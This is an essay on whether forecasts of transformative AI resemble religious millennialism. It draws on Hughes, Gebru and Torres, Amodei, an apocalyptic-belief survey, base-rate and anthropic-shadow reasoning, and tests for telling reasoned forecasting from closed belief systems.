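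In "Software Immortals", the philosopher Diane Proudfoot considers whether the belief that people will live forever as software is science or faith. Uploading shares a problem with doctrines of resurrection. A perfect copy of a dead woman may be her or only a replica, and a computer could run two copies, which can't both be her. Anyone who expects to survive this way relies on a philosophical view about personal identity that no trend in technology can confirm.

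### The charge of fideism

Forecasts of transformative technology may also resemble religious belief in resting on faith. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "Singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) treat it as something "at once weighty and unseen", like many objects of religious belief. People can believe in such things because of rational argument, observation, or faith alone, which philosophers call fideism. Bringsjord and Bringsjord find no arguments or observations that support belief in the Singularity, and conclude that believers are fideists. They add that even devout philosophers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz regarded fideism as little better than wishful thinking.

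In the published version, written with Paul Bello, they say they are not predicting that the Singularity won't happen. They object that people believe in it without evidence, an objection that evidence could answer. Forecasters had few measurements to offer in 2011, but they now have years of benchmark scores and estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Naam thinks they misread these figures, but that is a disagreement about data, which people don't have with someone who believes on faith alone.

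The charge is still plausible for predictions that go far beyond the data. Nobody has trend data on how a superintelligent AI would treat people or whether it could make them immortal. Forecasters may have arguments about these questions, but certainty about the answers is closer to what Bringsjord and Bringsjord describe.

### Hughes's types of millennialism

The sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes takes a more sympathetic view in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He borrows three types of millennialism from Christian theology, which differ in the role they give human action, and finds them in other religions and in politics.

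Premillennialists think everything will get much worse before God puts it right. Most are fatalists, who believe people can't change the timing or the outcome and can only save as many souls as possible beforehand. Hughes sees a secular version among Marxists who thought capitalism was bound to impoverish the workers and then unite them in revolution. Amillennialists believe the new age has already begun, through an institution such as the Catholic Church. Communists abroad who took Stalin's Soviet Union for a paradise believed something similar.

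Postmillennialists think that people have to build the new world themselves. This belief inspired Christian campaigns against slavery and alcohol, and Hughes compares it to Lenin's view that the workers needed a revolutionary party to lead them.

Hughes does not give each type a bias of its own. He describes four biases that cut across them:

- Utopian bias is excessive optimism, which leads people to underestimate risks.
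- Apocalyptic bias is excessive pessimism, which leads people to overestimate them.
- Fatalist bias is the belief that nothing people do will affect the outcome, which makes them passive.
- Messianic bias is the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in securing a good outcome.

Hughes's main example of utopianism is Kurzweil, who predicts the Singularity for 2045. Kurzweil admits that intelligent machines could destroy humanity but remains enthusiastic. He is also something of a fatalist, because he insists that technological progress has accelerated steadily through wars, plagues and depressions. For apocalypticism, Hughes cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 called on the world to voluntarily give up research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. Joy and Kurzweil largely agreed about which technologies were coming and when, and disagreed only about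 how they would turn out. Elsewhere, Hughes has called Yudkowsky's research institute messianic because it hoped to protect humanity by building a friendly AI.

Hughes thinks all four biases lead people to neglect ordinary politics. Fatalists think politics is useless, and messianists want support for their own mission rather than for a policy. People with these biases also tend to divide everyone into friends and enemies of the coming world, and in extreme cases this has led to violence. One of Hughes's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas.

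People who forecast catastrophe from AI today don't typically neglect politics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, some concerned participants lowered their estimates because policymakers had started paying attention. The AI Futures Project assumes in its latest dates that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which its forecasters wouldn't need to assume if they thought the outcome was fixed.

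Hughes doesn't think millennial feeling is always harmful. In the late 1990s people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because old software stored years as two digits. Some bought guns and generators, and some Christians saw a sign of the end times. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and little went wrong on the day. Many analysts believe this work prevented serious failures, though others dispute that all of it was necessary. Fear of bioterrorism may have been less useful. Hughes argues that it drew American money away from infectious diseases, which were more likely to kill people.

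Hughes concludes that people who know about these biases can better separate sound assessments of risk from their "psycho-cultural baggage". Pessimism is harder to identify as a bias than fatalism or messianism. Hughes accepts that apocalyptic anxiety was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis, so we can't call someone's pessimism a bias until we have some idea of how great the danger is. But we can check for fatalism by asking a forecaster how much a treaty would change her estimate, and for messianism by asking whether anyone outside her own group could solve the problem.

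### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look at the movements behind the forecasts. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they name seven of them, whose initials form the acronym:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism whose members hoped to live indefinitely
- singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should work towards a good one
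- cosmism, the hope that humans and their machines will spread through space and transform it
- rationalism, here meaning a movement to improve human reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people and ideas, and have their roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They trace the current race to build AGI to the same tradition. If they are right, people who promise a paradise and people who warn of extinction have more of their intellectual origins in common than their disagreements suggest.

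The history of research on extinction partly supports them. Beard and Torres say in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that the field began with an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, and that its second phase grew out of longtermism. But they note that artists and scientists were already thinking about human extinction as a natural event in the late nineteenth century. A person could therefore take the idea seriously without getting it from any movement in the bundle.

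At least one of the movements shows religious patterns. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied communities that aim to perfect human rationality and openly deride religion, yet return to religious stories and images. Her work is good evidence about those communities but weaker evidence about forecasters outside them, such as the AI researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys, or Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades researching neural networks before he warned about them.

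### Content, community and tone

People claim that forecasts of transformative technology resemble religious belief in what they predict, in the community of people who hold them, or in the tone those people use.

| Resemblance | In religion | In forecasts of AI | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | The Last Judgement is near | AGI will arrive within a few years | Content |
| Total change | The Kingdom of Heaven replaces the present world | Machines do all work, or humans lose control of history | Content |
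| Salvation or damnation | Heaven or hell | Abundance or extinction | Content, and tone if people mention no other outcome |
| Immortality | Resurrection in a purified body | Mind uploading, or an end to ageing | Content |
| An elect | The righteous, whom God will rescue | Early adopters who merge with machines | Content |
| An elect | The faithful, who alone know the truth | The few who say they understand what is coming | Community |
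| Prophets | Preachers who interpret the signs of the end | Famous forecasters with devoted readers | Community and tone |
| Sacrifice | Peasants who left their fields to follow a preacher | Employees who give up a career over the danger | Community |

People who forecast the imminent arrival of a transformative technology resemble millennialists in expecting total change soon. These resemblances are the easiest to find but the least informative, because anyone who makes such a forecast shares them. Someone who warned of nuclear war in 1962 shared them too. Hughes distinguishes that fear, which had a real and visible cause, from fear of an event in a supernatural prophecy.

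The resemblance is weaker for salvation and damnation. Damnation is a punishment from God, but *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a reply to critics of the Singularity, points out that serious writers on AI risk stress machines that are indifferent to people, not hostile to them. The paper argues that critics often attack the plots of films instead. In a forecast of extinction, an indifferent machine would kill believers and sceptics alike, so no chosen group would be saved.

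Moravec expects robots to replace humanity and take a few people with them to the stars, while those who stay too long on Earth are likely to be "eaten" for their matter and energy. Some people jokingly call such a future the techno-rapture, after the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

Many forecasters also expect something between paradise and extinction. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI's effects by 2040 were more likely to match electricity's than agriculture's. Matching electricity would be an enormous change, but it would not resemble salvation or damnation.

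We can learn about the people who hold a belief from their prophets and sacrifices. Both are as common in politics as in religion. An employee with good evidence of a danger might resign over it as readily as one with none.

Sceptics can also resemble religious believers. Turing responded to the objection that machines cannot think because thinking requires an immortal soul. Few AI sceptics would say this now, but some still assume that humans have a special quality that machines can never share. That assumption is closer in content to religious doctrine than a prediction about software engineering is, although these sceptics, like the forecasters, may have secular arguments for their view.

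### Amodei's warnings

Some forecasters welcome the comparison with religion. Hughes notes that the futurist John Smart likens his forecast, in which people and machines join in a global mind, to the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin's vision of humanity's union with God. The National Catholic Reporter describes the language people in Silicon Valley use about AI as increasingly religious. Other forecasters object to this religious tone, including Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and has complained about it twice.

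In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei criticised AI company leaders and people who warn about AI for talking as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, like prophets leading people to salvation. He thought it was dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned against thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. He recalled that when public worry about AI peaked a few years earlier, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

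Amodei makes such forecasts himself. In the 2024 essay he predicted that powerful AI could fit decades of medical progress into a few years and might double the human lifespan. In the 2026 essay he described dangers to the whole of civilisation. He therefore accepts much of the content that critics call religious, but objects to the tone and to leaders who see themselves as saviours.

His complaint embarrasses his own side, so it is stronger evidence that some of his colleagues talk like this than the same complaint from a critic would be. It gives less reason to think he avoids the fault himself, because the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to sound practical and few people would notice messianic thinking in themselves.

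### What counts as a religion

Whether these forecasts are religious depends partly on the definition of religion. Some scholars define religion by its beliefs. In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed belief in spiritual beings as the minimum definition. Most AI forecasts are not religious by that definition, since they involve only computers and the people who build them. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten members expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention or grace.

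One exception is Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" (*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). Even this group might fail Tylor's test, since its god would consist of hardware and software. Other people add the technology to a faith they already have. The Mormon Transhumanist Association draws parallels between the Singularity and Mormon teachings about the Millennium, when God will transform people's bodies and make them immortal. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, holds that the Singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

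Other scholars define religion by what it does for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined it as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites its followers in a moral community. He saw no essential difference between Christians celebrating the life of Christ and citizens commemorating a great event in their nation's history. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion quoted by PBS, gives a broader definition, saying that all religions are about achieving well-being. She says that millennialists expect salvation for a whole group at once.

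By a definition of this kind, some communities concerned with AI probably are religious, because they give their members a shared purpose, a moral code and the company of people who agree with them. Political parties, environmental groups and armies do the same. Hughes's examples of millennialism include fascism, revolutionary socialism and the American civil rights movement, which had very different aims and were not all mistaken. Calling AI forecasters religious under a definition this broad does not distinguish them from anyone else who hopes to change the world.

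A definition of religion by its social function also applies to groups rather than forecasts. Entering 1% on a questionnaire does not make a superforecaster part of a community, and someone may belong to a rationalist group for the friendships while thinking AGI is a century away. A critic who relies on this definition therefore describes how some people live, and needs a further argument to draw any conclusion about AI. Some critics, including Maciej Cegłowski, whose essay compares belief in superintelligence to a religion, think such a resemblance is a reason for doubt.

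### How Americans expect the world to end

If AI forecasts work like religious prophecies, we might expect people who believe them to respond in similar ways. The best evidence on this comes from a study of the general public, Billet, White and colleagues' *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). They developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. After registering their hypotheses and planned analysis, they surveyed 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

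The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief about the end of the world:

- how soon it will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal control the respondent has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which about a third of the American participants thought the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers recruited people for religious diversity, so the true figure for Americans may be lower. An Ipsos survey in 2012 found 22%. Fewer Americans expect Christ to return in their lifetime. The Pew Research Center found that 19% of Black, 14% of Hispanic and 8% of White Americans thought this would probably happen.

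People also mean different things by "end". Matthew Billet told DW for *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the planet. So the third who expect the end can't all be predicting what AI safety researchers predict.

Most participants in every religious group thought humans would play a part in the end of the world. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause, and tended to see the end as a step towards something better. People with no religion rarely held either belief and thought the end was further away. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, older people generally held such beliefs less strongly, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

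Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to one of five types of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

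People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

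This suggests that Hughes's fatalism goes with belief in a divine cause, not with belief that the end is near. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon shares the religious believer's view that the end is near, but she thinks humans will cause it. Among the participants, both of those beliefs went with taking risks more seriously, which suggests that she is more likely to demand action than to wait passively. She might also support measures that are too drastic, but people who call a forecast religious usually have a different fault in mind.

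The researchers were surprised to find that people who thought the end would be good were more tolerant of risk but also more willing to support extreme measures. Billet suggested to DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. Amodei dislikes a similar attitude in AI leaders who see themselves as bringing salvation. They might accept a large risk of disaster because they expect to control the technology and think the reward will be enormous.

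That is only a guess about AI leaders. The study was observational, so it can't establish that these beliefs cause people's responses. Only about 280 participants would have answered about technological risks, and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* says the researchers did not test in Canada whether the beliefs are linked to responses to risk. Nobody seems to have given the questionnaire to AI researchers, company executives or superforecasters. If someone did, we could see whether those who expect AI to transform the world answer more like evangelicals or more like other people with no religion.

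## Do earlier failed predictions of doom and utopia count against new ones?

People who compare AI forecasts with religious prophecies often add that the prophecies failed. They reason that people have predicted the end or the perfection of the world hundreds of times over the centuries and have always been wrong, so the next prediction will probably be wrong too. This argument requires only a count of how often such predictions have been right, not a theory about why people make them.

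Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the apocalypse, mostly made on Jewish, Christian or Muslim grounds. Thelot thinks that the prophesied AI apocalypse is no different from the earlier ones, and that the warnings therefore matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties than for policy.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay from April 2026, makes a similar argument about technology. People have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and now many expect AI to do it. Civilisation is still here, and the author concludes that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds supply. But the author also says that we should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

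A popular version of the argument also cites predictions of smaller harms. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 summarises it as the claim that people once said television would destroy the ability to read, coffee shops would destroy the social order and machines would put textile workers out of work, so we should be wary of anyone who wants to halt a new technology. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

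### A base rate from 200 failures

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The rule treats every possible success rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely before the count begins. It also assumes that the trials are independent and that the success rate stays the same. After 200 predictions with no successes, the chance that the next one is right is

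1 ÷ 202 ≈ 0.5%.

This is low, but slightly higher than the median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. It doesn't mean that prophets are right once in every 202 attempts, because the rule never gives zero and its estimate shrinks as the list of failures grows. With 2,000 failures, it would give 0.05%.

The failures are also far from independent, because many of the prophets were interpreting the same scriptures. If those scriptures contain no information about the date, every prediction based on them will fail for the same reason, and the two-hundredth failure adds very little evidence beyond the first few.

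A reader should start with the base rate and then adjust it for the evidence about the new prediction. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1 in 202, which is odds of 1 to 201. If she then finds evidence that would be 100 times as likely if the prediction were true than if it were false, the odds become 100 to 201, or a probability of about 33%. Because earlier predictions failed, she needs stronger evidence to believe a new one, but she should still consider that evidence.

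### Which predictions should we count?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which we take a starting probability. Any forecast belongs to many reference classes, and they give different starting probabilities. For example, a warning about AI is a prediction of the end of the world, but it may also be a scientist's warning about a mechanism. The table applies Laplace's rule to four classes. Only the 200 failures are a real count, and the other numbers are invented to show how the answer changes.

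| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the apocalypse, mostly religious | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Scientists' warnings that a particular mechanism could end civilisation | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Scientists' warnings of serious harm of any size | 20 | 8 | 41% |
| Forecasts that someone would succeed in building a new technology | 20 | 12 | 59% |

All five of the scientists' warnings in that class failed, but the estimate is still 14% because Laplace's rule starts at 50% and five failures lower it only that far. This is a general difficulty with narrow reference classes, which resemble the forecast closely but contain few cases. Broadening the class adds cases, but they may have little to do with the forecast.

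The classes are also relevant to different questions. Success in building new technologies is evidence about whether AGI will arrive, but not about whether it would kill anyone. Someone could therefore reasonably use the 59% for the arrival of AGI and a much lower figure for catastrophe.

The best reason to group past forecasts with a new one is that whatever made them succeed or fail also applies to the new one. A prophet who calculated the date of the Last Judgement from scripture was wrong because scripture contained no such information, which is no reason to doubt a forecast based on measurements of what AI systems can do. Cioffi (2022) observes in *This is the end* that since 2000 and 2012 passed safely, portents of doom have come mostly from United Nations climate reports, epidemiologists and the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to show how close they think the world is to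 catastrophe. The failure of predictions based on the Maya calendar is not evidence about the reliability of epidemiology.

A sceptic could reply that prophets and scientists err for the same reason, a weakness for stories of doom. If people always had this weakness, we would expect them to fear technological doom as soon as technology began to transform their lives. Palladium's history suggests that they didn't. From the 1860s, trains, mass production and electric light changed city life quickly, but the public did not fear that technology would destroy civilisation. Some intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but hardly anyone else took notice.

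The fear that war would destroy civilisation became popular only after the First World War, when people had seen what machine guns could do. They reasoned correctly that later weapons would be more destructive, and some foresaw the bombing of cities, although they overestimated its effect on the course of a war. Civilisation survived the next world war, so the most extreme predictions were wrong. But this fear had a better basis than the fear of a Maya apocalypse, so counting them as two failures of the same type would be misleading.

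Even with a suitable reference class, we have to count successful predictions as well as failed ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complains that lists of false alarms leave out real dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. To use false alarms as a base rate, a critic would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. A critic who looks for false alarms will always find another, so one more example is almost no evidence.

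Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Szilard worked out how to produce one. That one mistaken, confident denial is no better evidence about AI than one groundless fear about coffee, unless we know how often such denials are wrong.

It can also be hard to decide whether a prediction failed. According to Alexander, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee-house meetings did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Textile machines did put many hand weavers out of work. Some warnings on Palladium's list, such as those about nuclear war, have no date and could still come true. Others may have failed because people acted on them, as many analysts believe happened with the Y2K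 computer bug.

A reader who can't decide between two classes doesn't have to choose one. If she thinks a warning about AI is equally likely to belong with the prophecies and with the scientists' warnings about a mechanism, she can average the two figures:

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 14% ≈ 7%.

The result is much closer to half the higher figure than to the lower one. To lower her probability to about 0.5%, a critic would have to convince her that the warning almost certainly belongs with the prophecies. Her 7% is only as reliable as the invented count behind it, but the same would be true with real numbers.

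### Would anyone be left to record a success?

A believer may object that predictions of extinction could never have had a better record. If one had come true, nobody would have survived to record it, so we would find no successes however good the predictions were. This is an example of survivorship bias, the error of treating surviving cases as typical of all cases.

The survivorship objection applies to fewer predictions than it seems to. Most of those on Thelot's list are religious, and as Palladium notes, Christian millenarians expected Christ to turn the world into a permanent utopia, not to destroy it. If that had happened, many people would have been alive to see it. The objection also doesn't apply to secular predictions of utopia, since the people who expected communism to create a paradise lived to see that it hadn't. Nor does it apply to predictions of lesser disasters, because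 a famine caused by overpopulation would have left billions of witnesses.

That leaves the predictions that everyone would die. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that we systematically underestimate the risk of natural disasters that could kill everyone. We estimate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes from how often they have struck, but nobody can find in their own past a disaster that killed everyone. The paper calls these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow".

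They give an example in which the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is 50% in each period, and humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Worlds that still have people in them will mostly be worlds that had few eruptions. In those worlds, the share of periods with an eruption will be about

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the rate that the survivors find in their geological record.

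Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. If we already knew that the chance of an eruption in each period was 50%, we should expect to find one in about one period in 11. That doesn't mean people who find such a record should think the chance is 50%, because with eruptions that frequent, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago.

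Suppose the record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which humanity survived. We can compare a 50% chance of eruption with a chance of 1 in 11:

- Humanity's survival through all 11 periods is 281 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11 (39% compared with 0.14%).
- Given that humanity survived, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 50% (39% compared with 9.9%).
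- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow considers the factor of 3.9 but forgets the factor of 281, which Thomas calls a form of base-rate neglect. Once we include all the evidence, the observed rate is a good guide to the true one.

Thomas also explains why survivorship seems to matter here. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from their having avoided fatal heart attacks before the age of 100. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random and they had all lived to 100, he would have strong evidence that the diet was healthy. Neither case is exactly like ours, but on Thomas's analysis humanity's long survival is evidence, as the young people's survival would be.

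Thomas imagines a Martian to answer the objection that we differ from the researcher because our existence depended on the outcome. The Martian would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She studies the Earth's history, sees that no eruption has killed everyone, and reasonably concludes that such eruptions are rare. A human with the same records should agree with her, because learning that he is human gives him no further evidence about volcanoes.

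Other writers reach the same result in different ways. *Against Anthropic Shadow* replaces extinction with a disaster that sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky would also tend to find few disasters in their past, although the disasters threatened nobody's existence. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* considers the Cold War. Suppose it was equally likely beforehand that the risk of nuclear extinction was high, with a 1% chance of survival, or low, with a 90% chance. Having survived, we should put the probability that the risk was high at

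(0.5 × 1%) ÷ (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 90%) ≈ 1.1%.

Thomas acknowledges that the full analysis depends on how people should assign probabilities if they don't know who they are, which is disputed. But if Thomas is right, believers can't dismiss the absence of past extinctions as a survivorship effect. If each of 200 predictions had independently had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance of surviving them all would have been less than one in a billion.

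Survival is much weaker evidence against small risks and new ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) found that humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000. Thomas thinks this calculation needs no correction for survivorship. It applies to dangers that were present the whole time, such as asteroids, but not to a technology that nobody had built. We have also had few trials of dangerous technologies. If ten of them had each carried a 3% chance of extinction, the median specialist's estimate for AI in the 2022 tournament, humanity would still have had a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of surviving all ten. So our survival so far is roughly what someone who gave each of them 3% would have expected.

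### Readers who can't judge the arguments

Base rates matter most to people who can't judge the arguments for themselves. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thinks he is one of them. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, he recalls driving home through the Vermont woods at night while listening to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he stopped under a street light, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He gets the same feeling from scenarios in which an AI far more intelligent than humans takes over the world.

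Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who say a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of questions, their case seems irrefutable. On the inside view, which considers only the merits of the arguments, you should believe them. On the outside view, which considers who is making them and in what setting, you should conclude that the visitors are a cult, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

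He criticises fears of AI from both perspectives. One of his inside arguments is that a superior mind might not be able to control us, just as Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. He also argues that AI had improved by learning from more data, and that a trained system had no part it could keep adjusting to make itself better. That second argument looks weaker now that METR attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Inside arguments can gain or lose force as evidence arrives.

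The outside arguments are mostly about what the belief does to people. Cegłowski says it makes them grandiose and hungry for power, and gives them an excuse to neglect poverty. He compares this with communism, under which people heard that their lives would improve once the world was fixed. These may be good reasons to dislike the culture around AI, but a true belief can make people grandiose too. His comparison with religion bears more directly on whether the belief is true, as does his suspicion that very intelligent believers can win an argument whether or not they are right.

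Cegłowski credits Scott Alexander with describing this problem. Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning they would accept the conclusion of a valid argument even when it was unwelcome. Alexander had reason to think this skill dangerous, because every rival history of the ancient world had convinced him. His being convinced by an argument is therefore no evidence that it is true, so he should keep his starting probability.

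Alexander's conclusion then depends entirely on his reference class. To decide whether a warning about AI is more like a prophecy or an epidemiologist's forecast, he has to examine the reasoning behind it, which he doesn't trust himself to do. He can judge by what the people giving the warning look like, but that changes. Boing Boing was still recommending Cegłowski's talk in June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, but by then a Nobel laureate and former employees of AI companies were giving the warnings, and few of them resembled the robed visitors Cegłowski describes. Alexander also can't simply defer to experts, as he does on ancient history, because experts on AI disagree about extinction.

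The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, answered Cegłowski in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI accepts that an odd appearance is some evidence against an idea, but objects that it counts equally against unusual ideas that are correct. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who used that record to bet against the Wright brothers would have lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a listener going by base rates would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history has done that. MIRI argues that a method that always misses the first case of something is acceptable when experiments are cheap, but not when they are expensive.

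These examples have the same flaw as Russell's story about Rutherford, because MIRI chose people who turned out to be right. Suppose one in 1,000 people who expect to save a billion lives will do so. Someone who dismisses them all will be correct 99.9% of the time. But each claim still has a 0.1% chance of being true, so it may be worth checking if that is easy to do.

Cegłowski's own talk opens with the physicists at Los Alamos who asked, before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, whether the explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction would sustain itself, rather than dismissing the danger because earlier predictions of doom had failed, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate and says they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody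 has laws like that for AI, so an expert who checks the danger will be less sure of the result.

MIRI also says that once we have heard someone's arguments, we needn't put much weight on whether he looks like a crank. That doesn't help Cegłowski, who fears he can't tell good arguments from bad ones. A policy of distrusting alarming arguments is still reasonable for him, but under it he would have ignored the first warnings about tobacco and lead, and changed his mind only when most doctors agreed.

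Such a delay could be disastrous if the danger is extinction. MIRI argues that we lose little by starting work on AI safety early if the problem is easy, and a great deal by starting late if it is hard. The visitors in robes could say the same about preparing for the UFO. How much a reader should do therefore depends on what they would have to give up as well as on how likely the danger is. Paying competent people to look for mistakes in the argument costs little, so even a probability of 1 in 202 could justify it. Giving up a career or accepting emergency laws is a much greater sacrifice, and someone who can't judge the arguments can reasonably wait for better evidence before doing either.

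## How can reasoned forecasting be told apart from a closed belief system?

Waiting for better evidence helps only if people would change their minds when it came. Some systems of belief rule this out, because their followers can reconcile them with anything that happens. Careful forecasters and prophets sometimes make similar predictions, so we have to recognise such a system by how its followers hold their belief, and especially by what they do when events go against it.

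### How a belief can survive any evidence

An immunizing strategy protects a belief by making every possible observation seem either supportive or irrelevant. In *Here be Dragons* (2011), a study of pseudoscience, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes five types. People on any side of the AI debate could use them.

| Strategy | Boudry's example | A possible use in the debate about AI |
|---|---|---|
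| Moving the target | When Christ did not return in 1873–74 as predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses said he had returned invisibly | Predict "AGI by 2027" without defining it, then say that existing systems qualify |
| Explaining results only afterwards | People judge whether a healing ritual was done properly by whether the patient recovers | Call a fast year the start of the takeoff and a slow year the calm before it |
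| Conspiracy thinking | Missing evidence shows how well the conspirators hid it | Treat an AI company's warnings as marketing, and its reassurances as marketing too |
| Changing the rules of debate | A therapist says every patient is unique, so no trial can test the treatment | Say that no test could ever measure real intelligence |
| Invisible escape clauses | A parapsychologist blames a failed experiment on the presence of sceptics | Explain a missed date by secret progress inside the companies |

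Boudry treats explanations of disbelief as part of conspiracy thinking. Freud said that people rejected psychoanalysis because they were repressing the wishes it revealed, and some Marxists attributed criticism to bourgeois class consciousness. Debunking arguments can be used in the same way. A believer can attribute every objection to denial, and a sceptic can attribute every warning to religious longing, without answering any of them.

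Scientists also rescue theories from awkward evidence, and Boudry admits that there is often no clear point at which this becomes pseudoscience. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where to look for it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Their proposal exposed Newton's theory to a new test, unlike the claim that Christ had fulfilled the prophecy by returning invisibly.

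Probability theory sets a limit on what evidence can do for a belief. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible observation, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The probability we give a forecast today is an average of the probabilities we would give it after seeing some evidence E and after not seeing it. If seeing E would raise our confidence, not seeing it must lower it. Anyone who would become more confident whether or not they saw E has made a mistake.

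### Six tests

Six questions help to show whether a forecaster would notice being wrong:

- Does she make dated claims that other people can score?
- Has she named observations in advance that would change her forecast?
- Has she revised it in both directions?
- Does she publish scores of her past errors?
- Does she keep what she expects apart from what she hopes for?
- Does she answer people who disagree, or only diagnose them?

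A claim that others can score needs a definition and a date. It should preferably have a probability too, because without one we can't tell a bold guess from a firm conviction. A common score is the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If two people gave 90% and 10% to an event that didn't happen, their scores would be 0.81 and 0.01.

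Saying in advance which observations would change a forecast stops the forecaster from deciding what the evidence means after seeing which side it supports. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study did this when they estimated how much their forecasts would change if METR found dangerous abilities in AI.

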